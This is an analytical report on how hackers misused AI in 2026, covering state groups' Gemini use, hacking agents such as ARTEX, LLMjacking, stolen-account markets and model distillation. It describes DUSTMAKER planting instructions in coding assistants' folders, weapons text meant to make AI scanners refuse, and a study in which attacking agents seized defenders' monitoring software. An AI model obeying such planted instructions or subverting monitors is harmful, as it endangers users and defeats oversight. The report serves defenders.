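An unnamed China-linked espionage group tried to use Gemini to design what Mitchell calls an automated penetration-testing framework. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, but intruders can use the same software. The group wanted an agent that would observe a target's systems, reason about what to do and carry out discovery tasks such as port scanning and service parsing.

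A server offers each of its services, such as a website or a remote login, at a numbered port. A port scan checks which ports respond, and service parsing uses the responses to identify the program running on each one and often its version. Free tools have done both for decades, so the agent's reasoning would have been the new part. Suppose a scan of a museum's network finds a website, a ticketing system and a forgotten file server running software from 2019. An ordinary scanner would only list all three. The planned agent would presumably have picked out the file server to examine more closely, a choice that a person usually makes.

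CyberInsider reports that the group got no further than trying to build the framework. Even a finished version might have covered only the beginning of an attack, since SiliconANGLE describes its tasks as early intrusion work.

However, Google probably saw the project only through Gemini. It couldn't tell from Gemini's logs whether the group gave up after Google disabled its accounts or took its half-finished design to another company's model. In November, Otto reported that GTIG had seen a China-linked group building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage, but didn't say whether it was the same group. If it was, losing access to Gemini had not stopped the project, though the framework was apparently still unfinished.

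### A break-in pipeline and three companies' models

A separate China-linked group with a history of targeting government bodies worked on a pipeline for exploitation and post-exploitation. Post-exploitation is what an intruder does after breaking in, such as looking for credentials or moving to other machines. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the group used a tool called CC Switch to work with Claude, Gemini and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. It used the models to help write exploit scripts and spear-phishing lures, deceptive messages tailored to a particular recipient.

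Reports differ on how far this group got. Cybersecurity Dive says it "recently built" the pipeline, while Mitchell and SecurityWeek say it was experimenting with AI development tools to build one. The second version is more likely to be right, because two reports use the word "experimenting", which suggests that it probably comes from Google. A reporter summarizing that wording could easily have shortened it to "built". None of the three mentions a victim, so there is no public evidence that the group ever used the pipeline to break into anything.

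It is also unclear whether the pipeline would have contained a language model. Mitchell writes that the group used the models to debug errors, as ordinary programmers do. The finished pipeline could have been a set of scripts that ran in a fixed order without a model. SecurityWeek's phrase "AI-assisted" could equally describe such scripts or an agent that makes its own decisions during a break-in.

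The coverage doesn't explain why the group used three companies' models. It may have been comparing their quality, or turning to another model whenever one refused. Splitting the work makes it harder for each company to recognise it as part of an attack. If a group asks one model for the lure, another for a piece of the exploit and a third for help with an error message, the companies see only a business email, a question a student might ask and a routine fault. Google probably didn't learn about the other models from Gemini's logs alone. It may have recovered some of the group's files or heard from another company.

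### UNC6508's earlier campaign

In June 2026, GTIG described UNC6508's campaign against academic, medical and military research institutions in the United States and Canada. According to Hiru News, the campaign ran from September 2023 to November 2025, and the hackers wanted information on military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, artificial intelligence, unmanned vehicles, cyber warfare programmes and medical research. Google did not name the victims but said that together they employ thousands of people and have research budgets of billions of dollars.

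The group got in through flaws in servers running REDCap, a web application that many research organisations use for surveys and databases. In one documented case, it installed malware called INFINITERED, which collected credentials and survived software upgrades. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the group later used stolen credentials to get into an administrator's account. From that account, it used legitimate email rules to forward selected messages to its own account. Some victims didn't notice for more than a year.

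None of these techniques depends on AI. UNC6508 was patient and capable before GTIG linked it to a language model, so the model can't be the reason for its success.

### What a model in the victim's cloud hides

The September edition added that intruders had installed an open-weight model inside cloud environments they had compromised. Gizmodo writes that UNC6508 "has been observed" doing this, whereas SiliconANGLE and The Hacker News use the word "suspected". Ticong writes that GTIG suspects UNC6508 of doing it, which could reconcile these accounts if GTIG is confident that someone installed the model but less confident about who it was.

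The company that runs a commercial model can see an attacker's prompts, the account behind them and the IP address they came from. It can refuse a request, close the account or warn a victim whose name appears. When an attacker uses a model running in the victim's cloud, no AI company sees the conversation or has an account it can close.

A model running in the victim's own cloud would suit a spy who needs to search a large number of emails. For example, intruders might find 40,000 emails at a research hospital and want only the few hundred about a drug trial. If they gave the emails to Gemini, Google would have a record of them. With a model in the hospital's cloud, they could sort the emails there and take only the ones they wanted. The hospital's security staff would then have less outgoing traffic to notice, and the hospital would pay for the computing. There is no evidence that UNC6508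 did this.

The arrangement is much harder to hide from the victim, because a capable model is a very large file and needs powerful processors, which cloud companies charge for by the hour. Ticong notes that detection then depends more on the victim's own controls, and that research institutions may overlook the extra load because they already use so much computing. A genetics laboratory might attribute a doubled bill for cloud processors to a busy month, whereas a small law firm would question it.

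If the victim does notice, investigators could learn a lot, because the model, the software around it and any saved prompts would all be on machines the victim controls. If an attacker uses a commercial model instead, the victim's investigators usually have to ask the AI company for the prompts.

### Whether the model acted as an agent

The public evidence describes a hosted model but no agent. KFBK News Radio's *Chinese Hackers Use AI On Stolen Networks To Speed Up Attacks* (2026) says that Chinese groups were using AI agents on compromised networks to automate attacks, but Ticong, SiliconANGLE and The Hacker News describe only a model that the intruders had deployed. KFBK also discusses research by the security company Palo Alto Networks on Chinese-speaking attackers who did use agent frameworks, and it may have confused the two cases.

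To turn the model into an agent, the intruders would also have had to install software that let it run commands and read the results. An agent inside a network could explore it and try new routes unattended, whereas someone using a hosted chatbot still has to carry out those steps themselves.

Nobody has reported what the model was for. Gizmodo quotes GTIG as saying that the group is still researching "how to set up and use AI tools", including open models that it runs itself, and that it also looks for vulnerabilities in AI models. According to Ticong, UNC6508 has also targeted proprietary AI research, so it may have wanted the model partly to study it.

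The quotation doesn't show how GTIG knows what the group has been researching. UNC6508 may have asked Gemini how to set up a private model. Google's logs would then contain those questions but nothing the group later did with the model.

### Telegram bots and invented faces

The Russian and Iranian cases were less ambitious. UNC5792, a Russia-based group, experimented with AI models in bots that monitor Telegram channels for information of interest to the Russian authorities. Prokopenkov's conference talk *From the Battlefield to Your Phone* describes UNC5792 as part of the FSB, Russia's security service. According to the talk's summary, the group takes over the Signal accounts of senior officials, military leaders and non-governmental organisations, and collects intelligence from phones seized on the battlefield.

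A monitoring bot saves reading time. An analyst who follows 300 channels, each with 50 posts a day, would need almost 21 hours to read each day's 15,000 posts at five seconds per post. A keyword search for weapon names would shorten the list but miss a villager's complaint that army lorries had blocked the bridge all morning, which a language model could pick out.

But a bot that passes each post to a model and saves the answer repeats the same steps every time, so it is closer to a script than to an agent, unless the model also decides which channels to join or what to look into next. Mitchell doesn't mention it doing either. Monitoring public channels also isn't a stage of an intrusion, although it could help the group choose targets.

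Iranian operators used generative AI to write prompts for image generators, and used the images to build false personas. According to GTIG's description in Gizmodo, the prompts specified "camera angles, studio lighting, and realistic facial textures". A false persona, such as an invented journalist, needs a photograph that an online search can't trace to a real person, and a detailed prompt is more likely than a vague one to produce a convincing face. The operators also used AI to draft narratives that suited the Iranian state.

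Gizmodo overstates the model's role by saying that it defined these details "autonomously", because any chatbot will fill in details when asked for a long description. Gizmodo also says the images were for social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), while Mitchell puts them under influence operations. The same fake journalist could be used for either. Mitchell adds that Google had not observed anyone successfully using interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign, so people were presumably still running the personas' accounts.

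### Whether China-linked groups lead

Google doesn't appear to have said that China-linked groups lead the world in adopting AI for hacking, though several outlets' headlines about Chinese hackers could give that impression. None of the coverage quotes a ranking of countries from the September edition. International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) describes Chinese espionage groups as "among" those involved.

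The May 2026 edition comes closest to ranking the countries. It credits groups associated with China and North Korea with "sophisticated approaches toward AI-augmented vulnerability discovery and exploitation", but this covers only finding and exploiting software flaws, and it doesn't rank China above North Korea. The November 2025 edition lists North Korea, Iran and China, in that order, as continuing to misuse Gemini, and doesn't rank them either.

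The argument that China leads therefore rests on the cases themselves. SecurityWeek and Cybersecurity Dive name four more state-backed groups from the September edition.

| Group | Linked to | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Basin Castle | China | Profiling valuable targets, writing and translating lures, writing malware, fixing commands after a break-in |
| Ravine Castle (APT24) | China | Gathering intelligence, developing attack tools, writing propaganda, researching how to pass on leaked data anonymously |
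| Calanque Ion (APT42) | Iran | Finding email addresses, researching targets, translating lures, trying to reverse-engineer software |
| Midnight Neptune (UNC1069) | North Korea | Supporting cryptocurrency theft |

With these included, China-linked groups account for up to five of the nine state-backed cases in the coverage. The number of distinct groups may be smaller, because the two unnamed ones could be Basin Castle and Ravine Castle described differently.

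The groups' attempts are better evidence than their number. The two state-backed groups that tried to automate an attack were both linked to China, while the others mostly used AI for research, writing and translation. Other companies' reports are consistent with this. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, for example, describes a China-linked group that had Claude carry out much of an operation in 2025.

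However, Gemini's logs show only groups that use Gemini and get caught. Suppose one country has 40 hacking groups that use AI, four of which use Gemini, and a second country has ten, eight of which use Gemini. If Google catches half of the Gemini users from each country, it will report two groups from the first and four from the second. The second country will look twice as active, although it has a quarter as many groups using AI.

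China's share of the cases could be biased in either direction. Chinese groups may prefer American models more than Russian groups do, which would inflate China's share. Or many of them may already run open-weight models privately, which would hide them. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, reports that attackers use both commercial and open-weight models, but Google can't tell from its own logs how many use only open-weight models.

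Heavy use also makes a group easier to catch. The Record's *Nation state hackers using Gemini for malicious campaigns*, which covers an earlier edition of the tracker, describes a China-based group that used Gemini several days a week to troubleshoot code and research particular types of bugs. A group that asked two careful questions a month would probably escape notice, even if it were more skilled with AI. If China has more hacking groups than Iran, more Chinese groups will turn up even if each is no more likely to use AI than an Iranian one.

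A suspected criminal got further with agents than the China-linked groups did in the same quarter. The suspect had agents collecting thousands of credentials, while one China-linked group was trying to design an agent and the other was experimenting. China-linked groups probably account for more of Google's published state-backed cases than any other country's groups do, and they have tried more ambitious things with AI. But Google's evidence doesn't establish that they use AI more or better than others do.

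### Shared agents and the problem of attribution

Any comparison between countries also depends on knowing who was behind each attack. Analysts often identify a group by its techniques, such as the tools it prefers and the order of its steps. If several groups let the same agent carry out their attacks, the patterns that investigators find may come from the agent rather than from any one group. Anyone can download hacking agents such as Hexstrike and Strix. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that a Chinese-speaking operator used the same agent framework as others in a set of incidents that includes the July 2026 intrusion into Taiwanese government systems.

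Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, tested how well one model could imitate different groups. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the published profiles of three Russian groups, one Chinese group and one North Korean group, and had it attack two practice networks, one business and one military. Other AI agents defended the networks and had 30 minutes to prepare. The attacking agents compromised the business network in all ten attempts but never compromised the military network in ten attempts.

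On the business network, 55% to 80% of the techniques the agents used appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. The paper argues that this is close enough for investigators to mistake the imitation for the real group, and that an individual could now pass for a state-backed group. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents also took over the defenders' monitoring software and used it to send commands, although none of the profiles called for this.

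The match with the profiles is limited evidence, because most groups steal passwords and move from one machine to another. An agent imitating a Russian group might score nearly as well against the North Korean profile. The takeovers of the monitoring software are stronger evidence, because agents imitating different groups arrived at the same unusual move. But they were all attacking the same network, where the same software was available to take over. The 20 experiments covered five groups, two networks and two defending models, with only one run for each combination. Most of the authors work for Alias Robotics, a company that supplies security AI.

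Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that shared hacking toolkits such as Cobalt Strike and Metasploit had already made groups harder to tell apart before AI. Analysts coped by also looking at attackers' infrastructure (the servers and addresses they use), choice of targets and language.

iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities* reports that Luke McNamara, GTIG's deputy chief analyst, gave two reasons for linking UNC6508 to China. Its methods were broadly consistent with many years of China-linked hacking, and it collected information likely to interest the Chinese government. The targets are stronger evidence than the methods, which an imitator could quickly copy from a published profile, because few people would spend two years stealing research on medicine and Indo-Pacific strategy unless they wanted it. The targets still don't prove the link, since other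 governments would also want this research, and Beijing regularly denies carrying out or condoning illegal hacking.

AI weakens some of the other clues. Clumsy English in a lure used to suggest where its author came from, but Basin Castle now has language models draft and translate its lures. An AI assistant may have written the Russian comment in exploit_agent. Hackers could easily disguise their infrastructure even without AI, and UNC6508 sent its traffic through machines in the United States to make it look normal.

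But attackers who use commercial models also leave a new kind of evidence with the provider. Months of prompts can reveal an operator's language, working hours and interests, even if the account is in a false name. Google or Anthropic may be able to connect two attacks because the same account asked about both. Providers don't get this evidence when attackers run a private model, which may be one reason GTIG only suspects that the model in the victims' clouds belonged to UNC6508.

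## Malware, extortion and black markets aimed at companies' AI tools

GTIG suspects UNC6508 of installing its own model on victims' machines. The September edition also describes attackers who targeted AI that companies already had. They tampered with programmers' coding assistants, stole models and demanded money for them, and ran up AI bills in other people's names. Some tried to copy Gemini by sending it huge numbers of questions.

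### How TeamPCP poisoned shared software

Most programs contain code that their authors didn't write. A programmer who needs to draw a map or read a spreadsheet downloads a ready-made package from a public repository, such as PyPI for the Python language or npm for JavaScript. Docker Hub is a similar repository for containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with one of these packages and waits for its users to install it.

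UNC6780, the criminal group better known as TeamPCP, spread malware through software tools in a repeating cycle. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg's explanation. The group broke into a network where people were developing a popular tool and hid malware in it. The malware stole credentials from other developers who installed the tool. Some of these developers published their own tools, and the group used their credentials to hide malware in those too. A self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud carried out part of the cycle.

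In late March 2026, TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several projects, including the security scanner Trivy and LiteLLM, a gateway that connects a company's software to several AI providers. Google's May tracker singled out LiteLLM because so many companies used it, and warned that the compromise could expose many keys to AI services. Mandiant responded to numerous incidents resulting from these attacks, so there is good evidence of real victims.

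The attacks continued through the spring. In May, VentureBeat reported that a single wave had put 639 malicious package versions on npm, and the code-hosting site GitHub confirmed the theft of about 3,800 repositories. *Shai-Hulud hackers* (Cluley, 2026) lists OpenAI among the victims.

On 26 August, Australian police charged two men with a combined 14 offences. Police allege that both were "principal participants" who received payment in cryptocurrency (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). Estimates of the damage vary, and no court has tested them. Otto (2026, *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*) gives more than 1,000 compromised organisations, while the police statement quoted by Krebs refers to thousands of businesses. Underhill (2026, *Two Arrested in Australia Over TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks*) reports more than 500,000 stolen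 credentials.

The arrests may not end the attacks, because the source code for the third version of Shai-Hulud appeared online in May and anyone with moderate skill could adapt it. The public code also makes attacks harder to attribute. A match with TeamPCP's code, which was good evidence of the group's involvement in April, was much weaker evidence by June.

### From SANDCLOCK to DUSTMAKER

TeamPCP used two main programs to steal credentials. GTIG described the differences to The Hacker News, and they show how the group's interests shifted.

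| | SANDCLOCK | DUSTMAKER |
|---|---|---|
| In use | March and April 2026 | From April 2026 |
| Language | Mostly Python | JavaScript |
| Runs on | Linux | Several operating systems |
| Designed for | Systems that manage many containers | Automated build systems |
| Can break out of a container | Yes | No |
| Steals from cryptocurrency wallets | Yes | Some variants |
| Techniques aimed at AI tools | None | Planted instructions and text meant to stop AI scanners |

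SANDCLOCK could escape from containers, which are meant to isolate a program from the rest of the machine, and this gave it more to steal. DUSTMAKER cannot, possibly because it rarely needs to. An automated build system turns source code into a finished package and often publishes it, so malware running there may already have access to the credentials needed to poison the next package.

Build systems can also attach a signed certificate recording where and how a package was made. Lojo reports that DUSTMAKER took temporary identity tokens from a build system's memory and used them to publish poisoned packages with valid certificates. Such a certificate correctly identifies the build system but doesn't show that a thief was using it. Google warned that these packages could pass the automated trust checks that AI coding agents rely on. The 639 packages in VentureBeat's report also had valid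 certificates, so the technique at least got them published.

TeamPCP sold some of the credentials it stole and passed others to ransomware and extortion groups it partnered with. The people who used a stolen credential to break into a company may therefore not be the ones who stole it with malware.

### Instructions planted for someone else's assistant

Coding assistants look for instructions and settings in hidden folders inside each project. DUSTMAKER put its own files there.

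Suppose a theatre hires a programmer to repair its seat-booking page, and one of the project's packages contains DUSTMAKER. The malware plants a file among the instructions for the programmer's AI assistant, and the file contains an instruction to run a setup script. When the programmer asks the assistant to fix the seating plan, the assistant reads the planted file along with the real ones and may run the script before starting work. The programmer has seen the assistant prepare projects many times and has little reason to look closely. If the script runs, it can access whatever the assistant can, which may include the theatre's customer database.

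Mitchell reports that the malware also created commands that ran automatically when a developer opened or built a project, so some of these infections don't depend on tricking a model. An investigator who finds DUSTMAKER's files in an assistant's folder therefore can't assume that the assistant followed the instructions in them.

TeamPCP also published altered copies of Model Context Protocol servers, which let AI assistants use other programs, according to SiliconANGLE. ITPro reports that the group doctored package descriptions so that assistants would recommend malicious packages. This could work well on programmers who used to compare packages by reputation but now accept whichever one their assistant suggests.

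TeamPCP also tried to keep DUSTMAKER from being inspected. Many companies have a language model review new code, and AI companies train their models to refuse requests about weapons of mass destruction. TeamPCP put text about nuclear and biological weapons in comments at the top of some of its programs. Comments don't affect how a program runs, but a model reviewing the file reads them first. If the model refuses to continue, it may never examine the malicious code underneath.

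CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI’s safety guardrails against it* says that the group pasted in weapon schematics. SiliconANGLE instead describes extreme requests about such weapons, which is more plausible because a request is enough to provoke a refusal and criminals are unlikely to have real schematics. Google said only that the text was probably intended to cause refusals, and it hasn't reported how many scanners skipped the code. The trick is fairly easy to counter. A company can have a person check any file the AI refuses to review, remove the comments before the review, or search for the text, since a mention of biological toxins would be out of place in a package for drawing maps.

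The agent in these attacks belongs to the victim, who has given it access to the project. TeamPCP only has to get it to read a malicious instruction. The intruder in the six-hour theft used agents of their own, but none of this evidence shows TeamPCP doing so, and GTIG's description doesn't suggest that DUSTMAKER contains a language model or makes decisions. John Hultquist of GTIG put such groups in a newer category, which SiliconANGLE summarises as those that target AI systems as companies build them into their operations.

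The AI provider can't stop this attack simply by closing the account involved, because the account belongs to an honest programmer. The provider's logs may also show nothing more unusual than an assistant running a setup script. The programmer's employer is better placed to help, by requiring the assistant to ask for approval before it runs anything new.

### Models held to ransom

In the second quarter, Mandiant investigated several extortion cases in which thieves took AI material. SiliconANGLE reports that the victims were in the technology, healthcare and media sectors in North America and Europe.

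At a healthcare organisation, attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model, then threatened to publish both unless the victim paid. At a company that generates media with AI, they took source code, prompts, scripts for its models and "skills", which are files of instructions that an agent follows to do a particular task. They also took secrets such as keys, which might give access to other services. Mitchell doesn't say whether either victim paid.

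A media company of this kind may use the same underlying models as its rivals. Its prompts and skills could then be much of what customers pay for, and a competitor could use them within hours of a leak. The model's role in the healthcare case is less clear. Early publication of drug research could damage a patent application, so the thieves might have made the same threat even if they hadn't stolen the model. They may have taken the model only because it was on the same server as the research.

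These were probably ordinary extortion cases with a new kind of stolen property. There is no public evidence that the thieves used AI to break in, or that anyone ran the stolen model afterwards. Mandiant wrote in March 2026 that the most pressing AI problems were rarely attacks specific to AI, such as model theft. The cases from the following quarter are a reason to take model theft more seriously, but "several" cases is few for a unit of Mandiant's size, and Google hasn't said what share of its extortion work they make up.

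### AI computing at the victim's expense

In April 2026, an intruder found an exposed GitHub access token, which lets a developer's software sign in without a password. The token gave access to the victim's cloud environment. According to Mitchell, the intruder switched on the cloud company's AI services, installed tools for reaching models and started new machines. The intruder then asked for a higher limit on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models.

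That last request suggests the intruder planned to stay. It also risked detection, because cloud companies limit access to these chips partly to catch unusual demand, and a customer who had never used them might have noticed the request. Google hasn't said how long the intruder kept access or how large the bill was.

Security specialists call this LLMjacking, after "large language model". According to Business Standard (2026), the thief may be after the company's existing account with an AI provider and have little interest in its data. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes two other victims, a software architect who received a $25,000 bill in April for usage he hadn't authorised and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. The security company Sysdig estimates that costs can exceed $100,000 a day, according to Techzine.

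### The price of a stolen account

Thieves can sell stolen AI accounts instead of using them. GTIG found rising demand on black markets for access to Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin. Techzine reports that average prices doubled during 2026, while Mitchell describes them as "more than doubling". Neither gives the actual prices.

An average price can also rise without any product becoming more expensive. If a market sells 80 basic accounts at $10 and 20 premium ones at $100, the average is $28. If it later sells 40 basic and 60 premium accounts at the same prices, the average is $64. Premium coding tools have become more popular, so some of the increase may have come from a similar shift in sales.

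The supply comes partly from infostealers, malware that copies saved logins from people's computers. Okta, which sells login software, counted the session tokens in stolen data that appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026 and covered 5,871 machines. Session tokens are small files that keep a browser logged in. Gizmodo explains that anyone who copies a valid token can get into the account without the password or the second login check.

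Okta found 561 tokens for Anthropic's services, from 404 machines, but only 164 had not expired. It found 32 for Cursor, half of them still valid, and 9,829 for Google, of which 9,213 were valid. Google uses one login for all its services, so most of its tokens may have belonged to people who used Google only for email. This was a single collection, but it suggests that usable logins for specialised AI services are much scarcer than stolen email accounts, which would help to explain the prices.

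Mitchell reports that some infostealers now look for coding assistants' settings files as well as browser logins. These files may contain keys to AI services in plain text. A key can be worth more than a login because software can use it directly and its owner may not notice the theft until the bill arrives.

Buyers who want AI by the task can get it well below retail. Techzine reports that sellers offer stolen access at 40% to 60% below the retail price, and Okta describes a reseller of Claude access that charges 5% to 15% of the official rate. Work that costs $200 at retail would cost $80 to $120 from the sellers Techzine describes and $10 to $30 from the Claude reseller. Some vendors offer round-the-clock support and money-back guarantees, according to Gizmodo.

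Some of this access does not come from hacked companies. The reseller attributes its low prices to bonus credits on accounts it buys, so it may depend mostly on promotional offers from cloud companies. Selling by the task also lets one account serve many customers, so usage can stay cheap even as accounts become more expensive.

### Copying Gemini by asking it questions

A developer can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its files. The developer asks the model a large number of questions and trains a second model, which TechInformed calls a "student" model, on the answers. AI companies often distill their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. Google objects when outsiders distill Gemini, which breaks its terms of use.

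In February 2026, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract Gemini's reasoning. By September, it regularly saw such campaigns, some with more than 100 million prompts. The campaigns covered text, images, audio and video. 100 million prompts over 90 days would average about 13 a second, so software must have sent them.

The thousandfold difference between the two figures, seven months apart, isn't a fair measure of growth. The February campaign was one example with a narrow purpose, while the later ones covered several products. Google may also have become better at linking thousands of separate accounts to the same campaign, which would make campaigns look bigger.

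Gemini's logs show how many prompts arrived but not what the senders did with the answers, so Google can't easily tell whether a campaign used those answers to train a strong rival to Gemini or a model that nobody wanted to use.

Google calls the practice theft of intellectual property. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls this "a somewhat loaded position". AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission, which weakens their complaint when others learn from their models' output. The complaint is stronger where the copiers used stolen credentials, because those belonged to a third party who had not consented.

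The article also reports that Google described the people behind the February campaigns as "commercially motivated", which sounds more like rival AI developers than hackers. A student model that generates video does not help anyone break into a network, and a criminal who wants a private model can download an open-weight one for free. Of the thefts in the September edition, distillation is probably the least useful for building a hacking agent.

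### Whether stolen AI powers attackers' agents

An AI agent needs a model and machines to run on. A stolen API key can give hackers access to a model, with the requests billed to the key's owner and recorded by the provider under the owner's name. A hijacked cloud account can supply the machines and, if it includes graphics processors, can also run an open-weight model that no AI company monitors.

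Google's May tracker also said that intruders who reach a company's internal AI tools could use them to search for sensitive files or map the rest of the network, without needing to bring their own agent. Google gave no example of this happening.

Criminals buy stolen AI accounts and hijacked keys, which the security company Rapid7 lists among the products that help them use AI in their operations. Attackers can also get access without a break-in. The May tracker describes one China-linked group, UNC5673, that used software to pool several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts and share the cost. Another, UNC6201, tried to use a program that opened premium accounts and cancelled them immediately.

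The April intrusion could be an example of the link, depending on which account is right. Lojo writes that the intruder's containers ran "agent frameworks", whereas Mitchell describes tools for accessing models. Such tools pass requests to a model and would be as useful to a reseller as to a hacker. Even if Lojo is right, the agents may have been writing software for paying customers. Neither Lojo nor Mitchell mentions an attack on anyone else from those machines.

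Mitchell's article ends with GTIG calling an unnamed operation a move to "offensive agentic harvesting". The quotation comes soon after the April case, so a reader could easily connect the two, but "harvesting" fits the six-hour theft or the Recon platform much better.

The agents in the six-hour theft ran in a hijacked cloud environment, so stolen computing supported their attack, though it is unclear whether their access to a model was also stolen. Recon's operator could have used the AI-service keys among its secrets to pay for more searching, but CyberInsider doesn't report that this happened.

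Rankiteo's *GitHub and Google* describes a fraud case from outside Google's report, in which someone used stolen Gemini keys to automate an influence campaign on Telegram. Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker’s Fraud Campaign* (2026) appears to cover the same person, a Russian-speaking fraudster known as Bandcampro. It reports that Bandcampro also used Gemini as a "copilot" for hacking and stealing credentials.

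If both accounts are accurate, stolen access to a model probably helped with hacking. But "copilot" suggests a person who asked for help and stayed in charge, and the automated part of the operation consisted of scripts that wrote political posts in the voice of an American veteran. Rankiteo is also a weak source, since it summarizes another website's article. Google may be able to settle the question, because every request made with a stolen Gemini key would have gone through its systems.

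## Open-source hacking agents in live intrusions

A thief with a stolen AI account still needs software that lets the model run hacking tools and read the results, which anyone can download for free. In its May 2026 tracker, Google described a suspected China-linked threat actor that used two such programs, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform.

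Hexstrike and Strix are penetration-testing tools. By November, attackers were using so many such tools that security agencies in several countries had issued warnings about them. The agencies call them "agentic offensive frameworks", which is Google's term. The best known is ARTEX, which was not yet public when Google wrote about the other two.

### What the tools do for a tester

A county library might hire a tester to find out whether an outsider could read its borrowers' records. Working by hand, the tester runs one program to list the library's computers, another to look for outdated software and a third to check for weak passwords. Much of the skill is in using each program's output to decide what to try next.

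With an agentic tool, the tester types the goal in ordinary language and the model makes those judgements. It can follow several leads at once by giving each to a separate agent.

A memory system makes such a tool more useful on a long job by storing what the agents learn and returning the relevant parts later. For example, one agent might find a list of library staff in an old newsletter, and days later another might find a forgotten login page for the mobile library's timetable. Shared memory lets the second agent connect the page to the names without having to find the newsletter again, which it might not search for. Memory can also preserve mistakes. If one agent wrongly records a server as secure, the others may ignore it.

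The same features help an attacker who lacks a tester's training. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) says these tools reduce the skill an attack requires by chaining its steps together. The attacker still has to install the software, connect it to a model, avoid being traced and find a way to profit from the stolen data, but none of that requires knowing how to break into a server.

### ARTEX from release to withdrawal

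A user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub on 26 July 2026, according to Zorz's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The FBI also dates the release to July, but Greig dates it to August in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026). Greig names the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer.

ARTEX has no language model of its own, so each operator connects it to one. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models it works with. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' installations that researchers examined. They were cheap and capable, and had no observable safeguards when attackers presented the work as penetration testing. Gemini is not on the FBI's list, so Google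 could probably see very little of ARTEX users' activity in its own provider logs.

On 7 October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that somebody, probably a criminal after money, had used ARTEX to break into a South Korean finance company. The next day, ARTEX's developer removed it from GitHub and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. Other people had already copied, or forked, the project, and rebranded versions were circulating.

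It is unclear how many copies of ARTEX there were. Zorz reports more than 12,000 forks, or copies, while the FBI estimates that 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users had starred the project (roughly, bookmarked it). Popular projects normally have more stars than forks. CyberStrikeAI, a similar tool, had 7,400 stars and 1,300 forks. One of the ARTEX figures may be wrong, or automated accounts may have made many of the copies.

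### The warnings from Google and the FBI

In September, GTIG wrote that the more advanced attackers were beginning to move from prompting to agents. On 30 October, GTIG and Mandiant published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which presents the tools as a new paradigm of "machine-speed intrusions" and advises companies on dealing with them. The change in tone over eight weeks is striking, but the earlier report mostly described the spring, before ARTEX came out in July.

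In its 13 November alert, the FBI said that various attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in financial services, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged, administrator-level access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

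The alert cites published research for many of its claims, so it partly summarises what security companies had already found and is weak as independent confirmation of their reports. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) provided better confirmation on 30 November in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). CISA said it had itself responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. A spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected (*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026).

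The FBI's alert says that an attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service for storing copies of company data, "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer accounts, but this claim needs correcting. The text of the alert in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), printed six days later, refers to "attempted sign-ins", and Zorz also describes attempts. The attackers may have got into far fewer accounts.

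The alert also coincided with a run of failures at Microsoft, American banks and the US aviation authority, which encouraged speculation that ARTEX was behind them. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence of a link, and technical problems explained several of the failures.

The FBI's second notice, issued on 5 December, covered campaigns since October and added law enforcement to the list of targets. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI named no victims and announced no arrests in the notice.

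### Who used ARTEX

The reports that Zorz and Greig collected from CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Amazon describe both criminals and suspected spies.

| User of ARTEX | Reported by | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, probably criminal | CrowdStrike | Broke into a South Korean finance company |
| Vapor Panda, China-linked | CrowdStrike | Targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days, mostly in government and defence |
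| Storm-0940, China-linked | Microsoft | Attacked ConnectWise and tried to sign in to its customers' accounts |
| Unnamed attackers | Microsoft | Searched GitHub for leaked keys and used them to enter cloud accounts |
| Several groups with Chinese connections | Amazon | Stole credentials for AI services |

In the case Amazon described, the groups used stolen keys to pay for the AI models that ran their hacking agents, and the agents then searched for more keys. Amazon calls the groups "Chinese-nexus", but stealing AI credentials looks more like crime than espionage, so the label may describe where the groups operate rather than whom they work for.

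In the fastest reported attack, an agent used by Microsoft's unnamed attackers went from searching GitHub to stealing data in five minutes. It had found a working key, so it didn't have to break in. The FBI alert's figure of under three hours covers some intrusions that probably involved more obstacles.

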